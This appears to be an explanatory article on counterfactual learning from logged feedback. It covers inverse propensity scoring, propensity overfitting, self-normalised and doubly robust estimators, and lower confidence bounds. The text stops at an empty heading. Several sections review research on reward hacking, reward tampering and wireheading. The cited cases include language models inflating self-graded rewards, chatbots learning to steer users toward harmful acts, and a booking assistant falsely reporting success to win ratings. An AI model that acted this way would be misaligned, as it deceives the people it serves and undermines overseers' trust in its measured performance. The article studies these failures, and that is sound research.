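# Reward Tampering and Wireheading in Counterfactual Learning from Logged Feedback

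## What is learning from logged feedback, and what would tampering with it mean?

Learning from logged feedback improves an automated system by training it on records of what an earlier version did and how people responded. Search engines, advertising systems, recommenders and chatbots produce these records as they run, so the data cost very little. The field is called counterfactual learning because it uses the records to estimate how a different system would have done with the same users. Engineers mostly care whether the estimate is accurate. AI safety researchers also worry that a system trained this way may raise its measured score by means its designers did not intend, in the extreme case by interfering with the measurement.

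### One visit, one record

News sites are the standard example of logged feedback. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used logs from the front page of Yahoo!, which recorded information about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked on it. The logs don't show how the user would have reacted to any other article. Researchers call this "bandit" feedback, by analogy with a gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only what the machine he played pays out.

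The *context* is whatever the system can observe before it chooses an article, such as the time of day or the reader's location and browsing history. The *action* is the article it displays, and the *reward* is the number logged afterwards (1 for a click, 0 for none). A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each context. The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the site collected the log, and the *propensity* of a record is the probability that the logging policy gave to the action it took.

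Propensities exist because many systems choose partly at random. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that picked articles for the MSN site. In its simplest form, such a service follows its usual policy on most visits, picks uniformly at random on a small share of them, and logs the context, action, reward and propensity.

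### Why the plain average misleads

Suppose an engineer at the site wants to know a new policy's click rate. The engineer could measure it directly by running the policy on a random share of visitors. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on ad placement for the Bing search engine, note in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that this requires building the new version completely and that the experiment typically takes a couple of months. The log already exists, but its average reward is the old policy's click rate. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) describe such a log as biased, because it mostly contains the actions the old policy chose most often, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on the alternatives.

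Averaging each action separately does not fix this. Bottou and colleagues show why with a borrowed medical example that compares two kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors had used it for most of the easy cases. In the vocabulary above, the doctors were the logging policy, and the stone's size was the context that influenced their choice of action.

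The remedy is to count each record more or less heavily according to how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. Write $x$ for the context, $a$ for the action, $\bar r(x,a)$ for the average reward of that action in that context, $\pi$ for the new policy and $\pi_0$ for the logging policy. The value of the new policy is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big].$$

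All that happens between the two expressions is a multiplication and division by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The second one, though, is an average over actions that the *old* policy chose, and the log is a sample of exactly those. Replacing the expectation with the average over $n$ records, where $p_i$ is the logged propensity of record $i$, gives

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i .$$

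This is *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. The fraction is the record's *importance weight*, and judging a policy from another policy's log is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces the weighting idea to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Swaminathan and Joachims, like several others in this field, work with losses, where lower is better. Everything here is stated in rewards, which are losses with the sign changed, so higher is better.

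Suppose there are four visits by readers who look identical to the system, so context plays no role. The old policy shows a politics story three times in four and a sports story one time in four. The new policy would reverse those proportions.

| Visit | Article | Click | Propensity | New policy's probability | Weight | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | politics | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
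| 2 | politics | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | politics | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | sports | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |

The plain average is 2/4, or 0.5. The IPS estimate is (1/3 + 3)/4, or about 0.83. The click rates for each topic confirm this estimate. Politics drew one click in three showings and sports one in one, so a policy that shows sports three quarters of the time would average 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 clicks per showing, also about 0.83.

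The same weighting corrects the kidney stone illusion. If we estimate the propensities from the table of patients (for instance, 87 of the 357 people with small stones had surgery), the estimated recovery rate is about 83% if everybody has surgery and about 78% if everybody has the other procedure, which reverses the original overall figures. This works only if stone size was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and recovery, and nobody can be sure of that from the table. A website that chooses at random with known probabilities doesn't have this problem.

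IPS is unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over all the logs that chance might have produced, but the estimate from any one log can depend heavily on a single record. In the table, visitor 4's record supplies nine tenths of the total, and without that click the estimate would have been 0.08. With enough data and a modest change of policy, the method can be very accurate. Bottou and colleagues collected 22 million Bing result pages over five weeks while randomly varying the thresholds for showing ads in prominent positions. They used these data to estimate how other thresholds would have affected the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue. During the same weeks, they lowered the thresholds by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates.

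### What IPS needs

The formula first needs correct propensities. It divides by $p_i$, so an error there goes straight into the result. If the site in the example had shown sports half the time while its log recorded a quarter, every sports record would carry a weight of 3 instead of the correct 1.5. Such errors arise in ordinary operation. Agarwal and colleagues report that MSN's editors periodically locked a story in place, for example during breaking news, which could override the system's choice, and that typical systems would log only the override. Some companies never recorded probabilities. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) develops methods for that case and tests them on data from an online advertising company.

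The logging policy must also have given some probability to every action the new policy may take. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this full support and show that without it the estimate misses exactly the reward that the new policy would earn on the untried actions. If the old site had only ever shown politics, each record would have propensity 1 and weight 1/4. With one click in three, the estimate would settle at 0.08 for a policy whose real value is 0.83. The missing 0.75 is the sports clicks, which more data of the same kind cannot recover. Sachdeva and colleagues consider full support an unreasonable assumption for many real systems, particularly those with large catalogues of mostly unpopular items.

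A site could guarantee support by showing everything at random, but its readers would get worse recommendations and the estimates would be less accurate. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends the ten best. A thousand records from a logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform random choice. In practice, logs therefore contain few or no records of many possible recommendations, and the accuracy of an estimate depends heavily on which recommendations the new policy makes.

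A further condition is the *isolation assumption* that one interaction does not affect the users, contexts or rewards of later ones. Bottou and colleagues warn that such an assumption holds only up to a point.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Even a perfect estimate would only be an estimate of the *recorded reward*, the number in the log. The designers care about the *true reward* that this number stands for, such as whether the reader found the article worthwhile. An exaggerated headline gets the same recorded reward of 1 as an accurate one.

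*Reward hacking* is the umbrella term for gaining recorded reward by means the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five practical research problems and illustrates it with a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore closes its eyes. The paper also links the safety literature to work on logs, noting that one form of reward hacking had already come up in research on feedback loops in ad placement. It cites Bottou and colleagues and Swaminathan and Joachims for the counterfactual methods behind that research. In the paper's example, an algorithm prints popular ads in larger type, which brings them more clicks, and those clicks count as popularity. An ad with a brief lucky spell can then dominate permanently. The designers meant clicks to reveal which ads were useful, but the system's own display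 decisions obscured that information.

*Reward tampering* is a narrower term. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use it only for inappropriate influence on the process that determines the reward. They exclude "gaming", where the system gets a high reward by doing what a badly chosen reward function actually rewards. Not all influence is inappropriate, since any news site influences its readers. For tampering with the reward function, they define inappropriate influence in terms of the conditions designers rely on when they expect the implemented reward to match the intended one, for example that the system does not touch the reward code or the feedback that trains it. The system tampers when its influence makes one of those conditions fail.

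Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. *Wireheading* acts directly on the reward signal or the code that computes it, while *feedback tampering* acts on the people or data from which the reward is learned. On the news site, a policy that favours misleading headlines is gaming the click reward. A program that wrote 1s into the click column would be wireheading. A policy whose recommendations gradually turned readers into people who click on anything outrageous would be feedback tampering, provided the designers had relied on readers' own judgement.

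Authors define "wireheading" differently. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. Amodei and colleagues apply it to a system that tampers with the physical implementation of its reward. They include coercing a human who hands out the reward, which Everitt and colleagues' categories would place under feedback tampering. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, so the robot with closed eyes would seem to qualify. Their experiment also fits the narrow meaning. They trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward on a summarisation task, reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was near 0.05. From here on, "wireheading" has the narrow meaning.

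Evidence that language models tamper with reward, as distinct from gaming it, dates back at least to a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes that experiment as showing tampering "under constructed conditions". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups reward tampering with rewriting tests and exploiting logging systems, all of which an agent with tools can do while it works.

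### Where tampering could enter a finished log

Unlike such an agent, a learner that trains on a log of past clicks cannot alter the entries during training. Everitt and colleagues model systems that learn while they act, and say that tampering can occur when those actions take place in the same environment that computes the reward. They expect many of their results to carry over "in some form" to training on previously gathered data, but leave the details to later work. Amodei and colleagues list as a possible defence a reward function that designers train in advance, without interaction with the world, and then fix. On these grounds, learning from logs appears to be among the safest arrangements.

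Learning from logged feedback is safe only from the rewriting of past rewards. Recorded or estimated reward can still diverge from true reward in four ways.

**Errors in the estimate.** The logged rewards are fixed, but training maximises the IPS estimate, whose weights change with every candidate policy. A search over many policies will tend to find those whose estimates are high by chance. It may also produce *propensity overfitting*, in which the estimate improves because of the sum of the weights, not because the policy makes better choices. These errors are not tampering, because nothing outside the computer has changed. A live trial exposes them, because the policy gets fewer clicks than estimated.

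The reward can also be wrong to begin with. If it counts clicks, misleading headlines can produce both an excellent estimate and a successful live trial, because they do attract clicks. Better statistics would only lead to the wrong policy more reliably. This is reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues use the term. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it is gaming rather than tampering.

**Influence on later feedback.** When a site trains a policy on March's log and deploys it in April, the policy decides what April's readers see and so helps determine what April's log contains. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes, with the example of a content recommender and its shifting population of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing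 LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of their settings, the chatbot learned to nudge undecided users towards harmful acts, because the simulation gave those users a pleasant experience afterwards and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Of the four routes, only influence on the feedback process is reward tampering in the strict sense, and for most systems it would be feedback tampering. Wireheading would require actions that reach the logging code, which a program that can only choose among articles does not have.

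This route is not always easy to distinguish from a wrong reward. Williams and colleagues also had a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, which earned it a thumbs-up. This can be classed as a wrong reward, since the thumbs-up is a poor measure of service. It may also be tampering, because Everitt and colleagues include cases where a system corrupts the information on which its reward depends, and a false report to the rater looks very much like that. The answer depends on whether the user's knowledge of the facts counts as part of the reward process.

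**Corruption by outsiders.** People can also corrupt the log. Bottou and colleagues mention advertisers whose deceptive ads attract many clicks and send users to a spam site, and Williams and colleagues note that some users may rate strategically to steer a chatbot towards harmful behaviour. Both groups interfere with the feedback process, but this is not reward tampering in the strict sense, which requires the system under training to tamper with its own reward.

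## How can a learner raise its estimated reward without doing better?

IPS gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's reward if the policy was chosen before anyone looked at the log. Training uses the log to pick the policy with the highest estimate from among many, and that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. This is called overfitting, and it affects all learning from data.

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) identified another weakness, propensity overfitting, which is specific to logged feedback. The importance weights depend on the policy, so a learner can raise the IPS estimate by increasing the sum of the weights, even if the policy doesn't favor better actions.

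### Five records

Their example works for any number of inputs, but ten are enough to show the problem. A system receives one of ten equally likely inputs and gives one of ten answers. Each input has one right answer, which earns a reward of 2, and any wrong answer earns 1. The logging policy chooses answers uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/10. The log holds five records, each for a different input, and one of the five logged answers is right.

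If a policy always gives the same answer to the same input, each record whose logged answer it repeats has a weight of 1 divided by 1/10, which is 10, and every other record has a weight of 0. The perfect policy repeats only the one right answer in the log, so its IPS estimate is (10 × 2)/5 = 4, while its true value is 2. The estimate is too high because a fifth of the logged answers are right, whereas random answering gets only a tenth right in the long run.

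A policy that repeats all five logged answers and answers wrongly on the five inputs missing from the log has an estimated reward of (10 × 2 + 4 × 10 × 1)/5 = 12. It is right on only one input in ten, and its true average reward is 1.1. The estimate is six times the highest average reward any policy could achieve, and it would lead a program that maximises IPS to select this policy over the perfect one.

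With $k$ inputs and $k$ answers, the copying policy's estimate is at least $k$, while the best possible result is still 2. The estimate can therefore exceed the best possible result by any amount. In ordinary supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer, a program can also overfit, but its score on the training data can't exceed the highest reward on the scale.

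Copying the logged answers raises the estimate because each of them received a positive reward. Suppose the designers subtract 2 from every reward, which makes a right answer worth 0 and a wrong one −1. This doesn't change which policies are better. The copying policy's estimate drops to −8 and the perfect policy's to 0. But a policy that avoids all five logged answers also gets 0, because all its weights are 0, so it can tie with the perfect policy while being wrong on every input.

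A larger log would help in this example. With thousands of records, every input would appear with all ten answers, and no policy could repeat or avoid them all. But real contexts repeat less often. Hardly any two visits to a news site have identical features, so a flexible enough model can treat each record separately even in a very long log.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The remedy that Swaminathan and Joachims propose starts from a fact about the weights. If the logging policy has full support, the expected weight of a record is

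$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big]=1 ,$$

whatever the new policy is. The copying policy's weights average 10 and the avoiding policy's average 0, and both figures are warnings that the estimate is unreliable. The *self-normalised estimator* builds the warning into the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights. With $w_i$ for the weight of record $i$,

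$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

The copying policy now gets 12/10 = 1.2 and the perfect policy 4/2 = 2, close to their true values of 1.1 and 2. Each estimate is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it can't fall outside their range. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every estimate, so it no longer affects which policy ranks highest. The estimator is slightly biased on finite logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows and the mean weight approaches 1.

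| Policy | Mean weight | IPS | IPS after subtracting 2 from rewards | Self-normalised | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeats all five logged answers, wrong elsewhere | 10 | 12 | −8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Avoids all five logged answers, always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Repeats only the right logged answer, wrong elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.1 |

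Swaminathan and Joachims write that the new estimator resolves all the problems they had found in IPS. The last two rows of the table show two problems that remain. When a policy matches no logged action, the formula divides zero by zero. And a policy that avoids only the records with poor outcomes gets the same estimate as the perfect policy, although it is wrong on nine inputs out of ten. The two policies assign identical probabilities to all five logged answers, so neither the mean weight nor any other formula that uses only those probabilities can tell them apart.

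The policy doesn't need to give the right answer often. If it did so 1% of the time on that one input, the record's weight would fall from 10 to 0.1. That weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate would still be 2, although the policy's true value would be 1.001. In this case, the mean weight of 0.02 would at least look suspicious.

### Tests with known answers

Swaminathan and Joachims compared two training algorithms to see how much this matters in practice. POEM, from their earlier paper, maximises an IPS estimate with safeguards against high variance. Norm-POEM keeps the safeguards but replaces IPS with the self-normalised estimator. The tests used datasets in which each item has several possible labels and the correct ones are known. A model trained on 5% of the labelled items served as the logging policy and guessed labels for the whole training set four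 times. The only feedback the algorithms received was the number of wrong labels in each guess.

The table gives averages over ten runs on two of the four datasets, TMC, which has 22 possible labels per item, and LYRL, which has 4. The logging policies got 3.44 labels wrong per test item on TMC and 1.46 on LYRL.

| Algorithm | Constant added so that rewards are | TMC: mean weight | TMC: wrong labels | LYRL: mean weight | LYRL: wrong labels |
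|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POEM | positive | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| POEM | negative | 0.00 | 17.31 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| Norm-POEM | positive | 0.94 | 2.07 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Norm-POEM | negative | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Whether POEM learned a useful model depended on a constant added to the rewards, which has no bearing on which labels are correct. With positive rewards, POEM did nearly as well as Norm-POEM, although its mean weights were too high. It tended to pick models with very large parameters, which pushed the probability of every logged guess with a positive reward toward 1. With negative rewards, it learned to avoid the logged guesses almost completely, and on TMC it did worse than random guessing.

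Self-normalisation was not enough on its own. Without the variance penalty, the self-normalised version got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy it was supposed to improve on.

### Machine translation

Translation services normally show only the translation that their model ranks first, since showing any other would mean showing a worse one. Every propensity is therefore 1, and the log holds a single translation of each sentence. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the weaknesses in the five-record example are general and occur with or without random logging. As long as all rewards are positive, a policy maximises IPS by giving probability 1 to every logged output, including the bad ones. Under self-normalisation, it reaches the maximum by giving some probability to at least one record with the highest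 reward in the log and none to any record with a lower reward, so training would take probability away from even a translation that scored just below the best.

The probability that training removes from a logged translation has to go somewhere, and the estimate places no restriction on where. It may go to translations that are worse than the logged one, in which case the new system is worse than the old. One remedy is to stop training early, when results on separate validation data begin to decline. A more thorough one is to fit a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action, including those the log lacks. In its standard form, known as the *doubly robust* estimator, this gives

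$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the reward the model predicts for the new policy, and the other term corrects this prediction using the log. Moving probability away from a logged translation now raises the estimate only if that probability goes to translations with a high predicted reward.

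In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) tested a self-normalised variant on German-to-English translation of TED talks. The starting system scored 22.76 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Self-normalised training added 0.67 points. Including the reward predictor raised the gain to 1.41, and tuning the predictor's weight raised it to 2.02. A system tuned directly on human translations gained 2.82. On French-to-English news, the gains were between 0.94 and 1.13 points.

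The researchers used a BLEU score computed for each logged translation as the feedback, with no users involved, so the experiment tests the statistics but provides little evidence about real ratings. It also shows that an estimator can guide training well and still be a poor measure of success. When the researchers used similar estimators to predict the BLEU score of the system tuned on human translations, the average errors ranged from about 1 to 8 points, while the largest gain from training was about 2 points.

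### Shifting the rewards instead

Neural networks learn from small batches of records, which requires an objective that is a plain sum over records. The self-normalised estimator is a ratio of two sums and does not qualify. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, found a way round this, which they call BanditNet. Suppose the policy with the best self-normalised estimate has a mean weight of $S^*$. Among policies with that mean weight the denominator is constant, so the one with the best ratio is also the one with the best IPS estimate. The standard method for maximising under such a constraint, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, turns the problem into maximising

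$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(r_i-\lambda).$$

This is ordinary IPS with a constant subtracted from each reward. Nobody knows $S^*$ in advance, so BanditNet trains one network for each of several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the network with the best self-normalised estimate. In the five-record example, $\lambda=1.5$ makes a right answer worth 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The perfect policy then gets 1, the avoiding policy 0 and the copying policy −3. The policy that repeats only the right logged answer still ties with the perfect one.

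Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their logging policy mislabelled about 49% of the training photographs, and the log recorded only whether each guess was right. The trained networks mislabelled between 13% and 8.2% of new photographs, depending on the size of the log. With the largest logs, they matched a network trained on the correct labels. With no shift, a right guess was worth 0 and a wrong one −1, as in the second version of the five-record example, and training produced a network worse than the logging policy. The researchers also suggest using the mean weight to check for propensity overfitting. In this experiment, they would have discarded any network whose mean weight was outside 0.974 to 1.026.

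A constant shift works well on CIFAR-10 because only one label is right for each photograph. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, explain why it may fail elsewhere. A network flexible enough to treat every record separately will give probability 1 to any logged action whose shifted reward is positive. Suppose one article would earn 0.9 from a reader and another would earn 0.6, and the shift subtracts 0.5 from each reward. The network learns to show that reader whichever of the two articles is in the log. No single constant can prevent this when the second-best article for one reader earns more than the best article for another.

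Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR-10 by shifting all the rewards by a constant. Training went well when a right label was worth 0.9 and a wrong one −0.1, and much worse when the values were 1.1 and 0.1. Their analysis implies that more random logging, which normally makes estimates more accurate, makes this problem worse. Networks that predicted the reward of each label and then picked the label with the highest prediction did at least as well as those trained with the better shift. The researchers caution that this ranking may not hold when the logging policy never tried some actions or when actions are continuous.

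Later work treats these remedies as versions of one idea. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in training, self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation with a constant prediction both amount to shifting the rewards by a constant, and it derives a formula for the best shift. When only evaluating a policy, the estimator adds the constant back at the end. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that on large logs self-normalisation behaves like a shift by the policy's true value. The best constant, which is the covariance of $w_i$ and $w_i r_i$ divided by the variance of $w_i$, generally gives a smaller error. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

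Self-normalising the weights can greatly reduce an estimator's error. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that it cut one estimator's mean squared error from 315 to 11 in simulated rankings of 14 items, even though the part due to bias rose from 1 to 4.

### Settings outside the logged range

Self-normalisation relies on the weights averaging 1, which is only guaranteed if the logging policy gave some probability to everything the new policy might do. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how this breaks down when actions are continuous. In the paper, a short-video app ranks videos by multiplying its predictions of likes, shares and other behaviour by a set of numbers and adding up the results. These numbers are the actions. A natural way to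 explore is to draw each number uniformly from a limited range around its current setting. No logged setting will exactly equal the new one being evaluated, so the estimator spreads the new setting into a bell curve and gives the most weight to the records closest to it.

If the centre of the curve moves to or beyond the edge of the range, much of the curve covers settings that the app never tried. The mean weight falls below 1, and Jeunen and colleagues warn that dividing by it rewards the learner for moving away from the data. The numerator shrinks as well, so the estimate doesn't always rise, but it no longer measures the new policy's reward. Suppose the log covers settings from 0.9 to 1.1 and the new setting is 1.3. Only records near 1.1 have appreciable weight, so the estimate is roughly the reward at 1.1, regardless of the reward at 1.3. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing the exploratory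 settings from a bell curve too, because a bell curve has no edge.

### Predicted rewards

Engineers can also do without importance weights. They fit a model that predicts the reward of each action in each context, choose the actions with the highest predictions, and report the average of those predictions as the new policy's value. This avoids propensity overfitting, but choosing this way tends to select actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

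Suppose ten actions each have a true reward of 0.5, and a model predicts their rewards with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.65. A policy that picks the action with the highest prediction does no harm, because all ten are equally good, but the predicted improvement isn't real. This is called the winner's curse, or the optimiser's curse. It is compatible with the good results that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had with reward predictors, because they measured the actual rewards of the chosen actions rather than the predicted ones.

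In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, and 53 of them relied on predicted outcomes. To see how large the error could be, they simulated assigning refugees to cities where no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. A published prediction-based method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove those gains false, and after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research groups behind them developed estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes to establish its gains.

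A common safeguard is to split the data, train one model to choose the policy and train another to evaluate it. This makes the two models' random errors independent, but they may still share systematic errors. Bastani and colleagues note that common training methods pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Both models can therefore predict a roughly neutral result for a harmful option with few records, which makes a policy that uses it look better than it is. They show that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the models are accurate on the historical data, the original assignment was random, the right kind of model was available and the researchers split the data.

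Where assignment was random, they recommend IPS on records not used in training. This check also exposes propensity overfitting, because the copying policy's estimates would average 1.1 on fresh logs. It can be inconclusive when there are many possible actions, because the estimates then vary widely. Detecting a bad policy also doesn't produce a better one, so *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing policies partly by how likely they are to show a statistically significant gain in the later check.

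### How close is this to reward hacking?

In all these cases a program maximises a measure and ends up with a policy for which the measure is wrong. Jeunen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. AI safety researchers worry about the same tendency under the name "reward hacking".

When the policies run, misleading headlines do attract clicks, but the copying policy in the five-record example would collect a reward of only 1.1 per input, far below its estimate of 12. Copying raises the policy's estimated reward without raising its recorded reward.

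These policies do not tamper in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A policy's probabilities affect its training score through the importance weights, but the designers asked the program to choose those probabilities. The program changes nothing else, including the logged rewards, the code that computes the estimate and the users. The designers' mistake was to assume that an estimator which is accurate for a policy chosen in advance would also be accurate for the policy that maximises the estimate.

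## What do clipping, variance penalties and lower bounds guarantee?

Clipping, variance penalties and lower confidence bounds produce cautious estimates that a policy's actual reward will probably exceed. A learner can avoid many inflated estimates by ranking policies on these instead. At best, the methods guarantee a minimum recorded reward, with a stated probability, if users behave as they did when the site collected the log.

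### Dropping the heaviest records

A few records can have weights so large that they dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues address this by *clipping*, which means choosing a threshold $R$ and setting every weight at or above it to zero. They got consistent results by setting $R$ to the fifth-largest weight in the log, though they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing $R$ before seeing the data. Later authors more often keep the high-weight records and cap their weights.

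If rewards can't be negative, dropping records can only lower the estimate, and there is a limit to how much. Weights average 1 under full support, so any shortfall after clipping is the share of the new policy's choices that the log covers too thinly or not at all. Each of these choices earns between 0 and the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$. If $\bar V$ is the expected clipped estimate and $\bar W$ the expected clipped weight, then

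$$\bar V(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;\bar V(\pi)+r_{\max}\,\big(1-\bar W(\pi)\big).$$

Bottou and colleagues call this range the *inner confidence interval*. The *outer confidence interval* covers the sampling error in estimating $\bar V$ from a finite log. If the outer interval is wide, the engineers need more data of the same kind. If the inner interval is wide, more of the same data won't help much, and they should change the logging policy to include the missing actions.

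For the news site that had only ever shown politics, plain IPS estimated the sports-heavy policy's value at 0.08 with no sign of error, although the true value was 0.83. The weights average only 0.25, so the inner interval runs from 0.08 to 0.08 + (1 − 0.25) = 0.83. The true value is at the upper end because every reader shown a sports story clicked.

In the Bing experiment, which used real traffic, the engine multiplied the reserve prices (the scores an ad needs for a prominent position) by a random factor on each of the 22 million result pages. The factor averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of pages. The inner intervals were narrow within that range and widened sharply outside it. Bottou and colleagues checked the estimates against a group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, well inside the range, so the close match confirms the method only where the log had good coverage.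 Randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with unrandomised traffic and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

Bottou and colleagues also narrowed the inner intervals without collecting more data. Users react to the ads they see, not to the hidden reserve, and many reserves would have produced the same page. The weight can therefore be computed from the probabilities of showing that set of ads instead of the probabilities of drawing that exact reserve. A page for which no ad was eligible would have looked the same under any reserve, so its weight is always 1. This change considerably extended the range of reserves for which they could estimate clicks accurately.

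### Choosing by the lower bound

Bottou and colleagues choose a setting by maximising the estimate of the lower end of the inner interval, $\bar V$. They argue that maximising the plain IPS estimate would be unwise because the maximum could lie where the log has hardly any data.

Justifying such a choice requires confidence intervals that hold for all candidates at once. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value for one policy in twenty, and a search for the highest figure tends to find those policies. With 1,000 candidates, overall confidence is at least 95% if each interval fails at most 0.005% of the time, which roughly doubles its width under a normal approximation. With infinitely many candidates, the correction uses a measure of how flexible the whole set of policies is instead of the number of candidates.

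Suppose $L(\pi)$ is a lower bound that holds for every candidate at once. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest bound and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true value. Then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi^*)\;=\;V(\pi^*)-\big[V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\big].$$

Under *pessimism*, the learner chooses the policy whose value has the highest lower bound. The chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most the gap between the best policy's value and the lower bound on that value. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that the estimates therefore only need to be precise for policies close to the best. A learner that picks the policy with the highest plain estimate needs precise estimates for every candidate, since one badly inflated estimate can mislead it. If the logging policy rarely took the best policy's actions, however, the gap is wide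 and the policy chosen under pessimism may be far from the best.

Bottou and colleagues applied their rule to tuning Bing's ad auctions. They collected 12 million result pages over four weeks while randomly varying the reserves and an exponent that sets the weight of the predicted click probability relative to the advertiser's bid. They then looked for the best pair of settings for each group of similar queries, while limiting the average number of prominent ads. Replaying the auctions with simulated users would have been simpler but would have relied on the same click predictions whose errors the exponent was meant to correct.

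Bottou and colleagues chose the estimated value of the clicks to advertisers as the objective. They avoided Bing's revenue because a program could increase it simply by raising prices. They could not have used a confidence interval to choose this reward. They plot the estimates for one group of queries but report no live trial of the tuned settings.

### Counterfactual risk minimisation

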